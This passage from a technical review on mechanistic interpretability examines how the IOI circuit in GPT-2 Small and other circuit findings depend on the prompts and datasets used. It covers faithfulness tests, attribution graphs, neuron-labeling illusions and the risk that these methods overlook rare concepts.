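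This intervention keeps the feature within its normal range. A much larger change would be less informative, because the experiments with ROME showed that a strong enough edit can change an answer even when it is made at a place the model does not normally rely on. If the intervention did not change the answer, that would also be hard to interpret, because the model might use the direction but have another route to the same fact. Researchers would need to repeat the test with the likely backup routes disabled.

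## Showcase prompts and what they leave out

The circuits researchers find depend on their prompts, just as the features an SAE finds depend on its training text. Many widely held beliefs about circuits come from a few prompts that are short, easy to score and about familiar things. One of the most studied prompts is about two people at a store.

### Mary and John go to the store

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the answer, "Mary", is the indirect object.

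The prompts followed 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each name, place and object was a single token, so that prompts from the same template lined up position by position. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3 percent of 100,000 prompts.

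A model could solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that seemed to work this way. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already appeared. Induction heads produce a similar signal with help from previous-token heads. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this signal to make later heads attend less to both mentions of John. Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Negative name-mover heads have the opposite effect, and backup heads take over when researchers disable the ordinary name movers.

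The researchers scored the circuit by its logit difference, the logarithm of how many times more probable "Mary" is than "John". The full model averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. When they replaced the outputs of all attention heads outside the circuit with averages, the score fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's score. They left the feed-forward layers intact, so the circuit does not explain what those layers contribute.

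A harder test disables the same heads in both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit includes every part that helps with the task, both should get worse by about the same amount. For some combinations of heads, however, their scores differed by as much as 3.09, so parts of the model outside the circuit must also be able to help.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists practical reasons to keep using IOI, including a one-token answer that is easy to score, prompts that vary in controlled ways, and earlier research to compare results with. The last reason can keep a task central to the field whether or not it is typical of what models do.

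### The same circuit on altered prompts

If the model discards every repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the mention of John's gift. The model then rated the wrong name more likely 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. The researchers could thus correctly predict a weakness on prompts they had not used to find the circuit.

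But the model still scored the right name higher most of the time, which the simple procedure does not explain. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran both the circuit and the full model on similar prompts, 200 of each kind. The table shows their logit differences.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit divided by model |
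|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| One extra mention of Mary | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Two extra mentions of Mary | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how they tested the circuit. In the original prompts only John's name is repeated, so the circuit includes a route from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". The test blocks every route outside the circuit, so the repeated "Mary" cannot interfere with the circuit as it does with the full model, and the circuit always suppresses John.

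When they searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the original heads again. The new circuits shared 92 percent of their connections with the original when the prompts had one extra mention and 85 percent when they had two. The parts of the circuit therefore carried over to the altered prompts, but the simple procedure and the faithfulness score did not.

### Failures that an average hides

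uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from the full model. They combined 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, which supplied the replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's.

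For the IOI circuit, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may be inactive in most contexts but respond to romantic ones.

This failure occurred on common inputs. The dataset had only eight objects, each equally likely, so kisses and necklaces together appeared in about a quarter of the prompts. If a circuit reproduced 95 percent of a model's performance on the other prompts and only 65 percent on these, its average would still be 87.5 percent. The paper also notes that the circuit might do very badly with objects outside the list.

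Their test was harsher than the original because it compared predictions for every token in the vocabulary, whereas the logit difference uses only the two names. The corrupted prompts could also differ in place and object as well as names, which may account for some of the divergence. That mismatch probably does not explain the romantic pattern, which was even clearer in earlier tests that kept the corrupted prompt fixed.

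Another circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, held up better. Its largest divergence was 5.31, about the same as the IOI circuit's average. Even in the ten worst cases, its top prediction matched the model's. The largest errors occurred with starting years late in the century, which leave few valid answers. The researchers say this pattern could have been predicted.

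### Different templates for one task

Rewording a prompt can change the circuit much more than adding a sentence did. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (June 2026), Wu, Tonin and Cevher separately found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts with different templates. In GPT-2 Small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. They also found that circuits depended on the template for IOI and for the task with years, and in Pythia-160M.

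Many earlier studies averaged over several templates, on the assumption that a model has one circuit for each task. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. They also studied sparse training, which tends to produce more compact circuits, but found no strong evidence that it solved the problem.

Low overlap is not enough to show that the computations differ. Copying circuits found with different words also had different connections but did the same thing. Circuits from the two groups of templates overlapped much less than those in the copying study, but each template circuit came from a single prompt, which makes the search noisier. A stronger test would run circuits from one group on prompts from the other.

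Wu and colleagues also explain why a circuit with a good average can score terribly on some individual prompts. They define unfaithfulness as

|1 − (change in the circuit's output / change in the model's output)|

where each change is the difference between the original prompt and a corrupted one. Suppose the model's output changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.75. The score is about 0.06, where zero is perfect. If the model's output changes by only 0.04 and the circuit's by −0.01, the score is 1.25, although the circuit is again off by 0.05. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the extreme scores come from the measure, not from defects in the circuit.

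Activation-patching scores for obscure facts have the same problem. Researchers who compare circuits on famous and obscure people should therefore report the absolute error as well as the ratio.

### Explaining a single question

Most circuit studies explain a skill, such as IOI, using many similar prompts. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) instead tried to explain how a model answers a single question. They tested the method on tasks including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, circuits with about 5,000 connections, or 1.3 percent of the total, recovered on average about 60 percent of the model's performance on an MMLU question.

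Standard methods of searching for circuits worked poorly on single questions. On astronomy questions, one of them needed about a quarter of the model's connections to do better than a random selection. Wu and Barez noticed that a search on a paraphrase could find a good circuit for the original question when a search on the original had failed. Their method therefore generates several candidate circuits and keeps the best. Some of the improvement may be luck, since the best of several noisy candidates tends to look good.

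The paraphrase result, which Wu and Barez illustrate with an IOI prompt, also qualifies the finding about templates. If a circuit found with one wording explains the model's answer to another, the two wordings rely on at least some of the same parts of the model.

The method does not need hundreds of similar facts, which is an advantage when studying rare ones. A researcher could apply it to one correct answer about the Conner House. But it still needs a clear difference between the original question and a corrupted version. Wu and Barez keep their score between zero and one, which prevents absurd values but does not remove the problem with small changes. In the example above, where the model's output changes by 0.04, the circuit would score zero.

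### Attribution graphs that worked

Attribution graphs, the method used to find the default-refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also explain one prompt at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to measure precisely. They also chose the prompts themselves, so the success rate on a random sample of users' prompts could be quite different.

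The published examples come from the successes. In one, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step in that example, but it doesn't show how often the model works this way.

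Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". To build a graph, they replace the model's feed-forward layers with a simpler approximation that has 30 million features. The graph represents what the approximation misses as "error nodes", which they cannot interpret. An SAE is less likely to have a feature for a rare concept, and the same is probably true of this approximation. Prompts about obscure subjects would then be more likely to produce graphs that researchers cannot explain, and so less likely to be published.

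Their study of poetry shows that a failure can be hard to interpret. In about half of the poems they examined, features for a rhyming word were active before the model began the line ending in that word. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the approximation may have lacked features for the planned words. A graph that showed no path from an obscure person to a correct answer would be ambiguous in the same way.

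The graphs also cannot explain the model's attention patterns, because the method holds them fixed, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. In the standard account of fact recall, attention extracts the answer from the subject's activation, so the graphs leave part of that step unexplained for common facts too.

The estimate of a quarter dates from March 2025, and it is unclear how far newer methods have improved on it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, by Birardi and Paulo, reports that even graphs for short prompts can have thousands of nodes, and describes a way to automate part of the interpretation. An earlier post on the method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, expressed medium confidence in it for short factual prompts on a small model, but low confidence that it would generalise to long reasoning or larger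 models without changes.

### The top examples depend on the dataset

Researchers often decide what a neuron or feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. The top sentences for one neuron in BERT, an earlier language model, suggested a pattern involving song titles. When they instead used a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the same neuron's top sentences had nothing to do with song titles.

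Other neurons had the same problem. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Each dataset covers only part of what the model can represent, so the examples in it that activate a neuron most strongly may share a property that the neuron does not specifically respond to. Some directions in BERT's activations, however, kept a consistent meaning across datasets.

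This illusion is a particular risk for rare concepts. Suppose a feature responds most strongly to one obscure borough and weakly to suburbs in general. If the sample never mentions the borough, the top examples will all be about suburbs, and researchers will label it a suburb feature. They may then conclude that the model has no feature for the borough.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports a version of this check for neurons that predict particular tokens. The top prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a collection of many datasets. A pattern is more convincing when it appears in more than one dataset, but this check does not help if the concept is missing from the whole sample.

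### Important features can be hard to see

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes another reason researchers may overlook part of what a model does. In one experiment it discusses, a small network had to report two properties of a list of ones and zeros. One property was easy because a weighted sum of the inputs could determine it, while the other was hard because it depended on a complicated, non-linear combination of inputs. The network learned to report both perfectly, even on inputs it had not seen in training.

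In the last layer before the output, the easy property explained more than 50 percent of the variation in the network's activations and the hard one only about 5 percent. Many units that carried information about the hard property responded more to the easy one. A researcher who looked only at the main directions of variation would see clear groups for the easy property and almost no sign of the hard one, although both mattered equally to the output.

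Comparisons between networks were also misleading. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard one.

The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn easy properties first, and the properties they learn first take up more of the representation. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not remove it. A network can also compute a non-linear property in several ways, and mixing them spreads the signal over more directions.

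The experiment varied difficulty, not frequency, but Lampinen and colleagues say that a property's prevalence in the training data produces a similar bias. They say such biases also occur in transformers, the type of network used for language models. A rare concept could therefore have a weak signal in the activations even if the model uses it reliably.

An SAE may then have no feature for the concept, because its sparsity penalty disfavors weak signals. Variation grows with the square of strength, so a concept that accounts for a tenth as much variation as another has about a third of its strength. With the penalty used for Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept of strength 5 would be worth a feature but one of strength 1.6 would not, even if both were equally common. Rarity would put a concept with a weak signal at a further disadvantage.

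### Do the clear cases carry over?

Wang and colleagues defend their narrow example by comparing it to model organisms in biology. Biologists learn about many species by studying a few in detail, and studying a convenient prompt might similarly reveal mechanisms that a model uses elsewhere. Starting with rare names, unclear answers and several competing mechanisms would make it hard to discover anything.

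The IOI results partly support this defence. Although the prompts were artificial, the circuit contained induction heads, which researchers already knew from other tasks, and the same name-moving heads worked on altered prompts. But the altered prompts also showed that the original description was too simple. The defence is therefore more convincing for a circuit's parts than for the procedure researchers think those parts carry out.

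Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways a finding about one model might carry over to another. The two models might have components that do the same job, appear at the same point in training, occupy similar layers, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the weights. A finding could carry over in some of these ways but not others.

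Trott tested two of them on heads that attend to the previous token, using four small Pythia models, each trained from nine different random starting points. The heads consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their positions were much less consistent. So it is reasonable to expect another Pythia model to develop such heads at about the same time, but not necessarily in the same layer.

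The same distinctions could help compare rare and common items within one model. For example, a model might process rare names with heads that do the same job as those it uses for common names but sit in different layers. Calling the mechanism "the same" without saying in which respect would hide that difference.

Few studies check whether findings carry over. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most circuit research examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint, so it is usually unclear whether a circuit also exists in a larger version of the model or one trained from another random start.

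Most of the evidence on IOI concerns the form of the prompt rather than rarity. Nainani and colleagues added mentions of a name, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso recombined objects and places, and Wu and colleagues compared templates. These experiments show that a circuit's score may not hold outside the prompts used to find it. That is a good reason to test rare names, but it doesn't show whether the circuit would fail on them.

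A direct test would keep the template fixed and change only how common the names are. It could start with single-token names from several frequency bands and compare the circuit with the full model in each band. Multi-token names, such as Doğan Güzel, would be harder to test because the model might use different heads to copy them.

### Choosing better prompts

One remedy already in use is to sample many prompts at random and report the worst results along with the average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that about 1,050 independent prompts are enough to put an upper limit on the error for 99 percent of inputs with 95 percent confidence. Covering 99.9 percent of inputs with 99.9 percent confidence takes about 31,000. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37 percent chance of missing a failure that affects one input in a thousand.

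Researchers can also study failures. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* compared GPT-2 Small's activations on the IOI prompts it got right, which were 79.7 percent of the total, with its activations on those it got wrong. Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3 percent was probably higher because they compared the right name only with the other person's name, not with every possible answer. Lindsey and colleagues' estimate that their method works on a quarter of prompts is also useful because it shows how often the method fails. It would be more useful if researchers reported it separately for familiar and obscure subjects.

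Testing a circuit on new prompts shows whether it explains more than the examples used to find it, while repeating the search on fresh samples shows how stable the circuit is. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, and their new method found circuits at least as consistent as those from the standard method.

Random sampling alone will not produce many rare examples, because a few very common concepts account for most mentions. To study rare concepts, researchers would have to draw from a list of distinct concepts or choose a fixed number from each frequency band, as the copying study did with words. They would also need to report how many items in each band they discarded because the model answered incorrectly or the method found no clear explanation.
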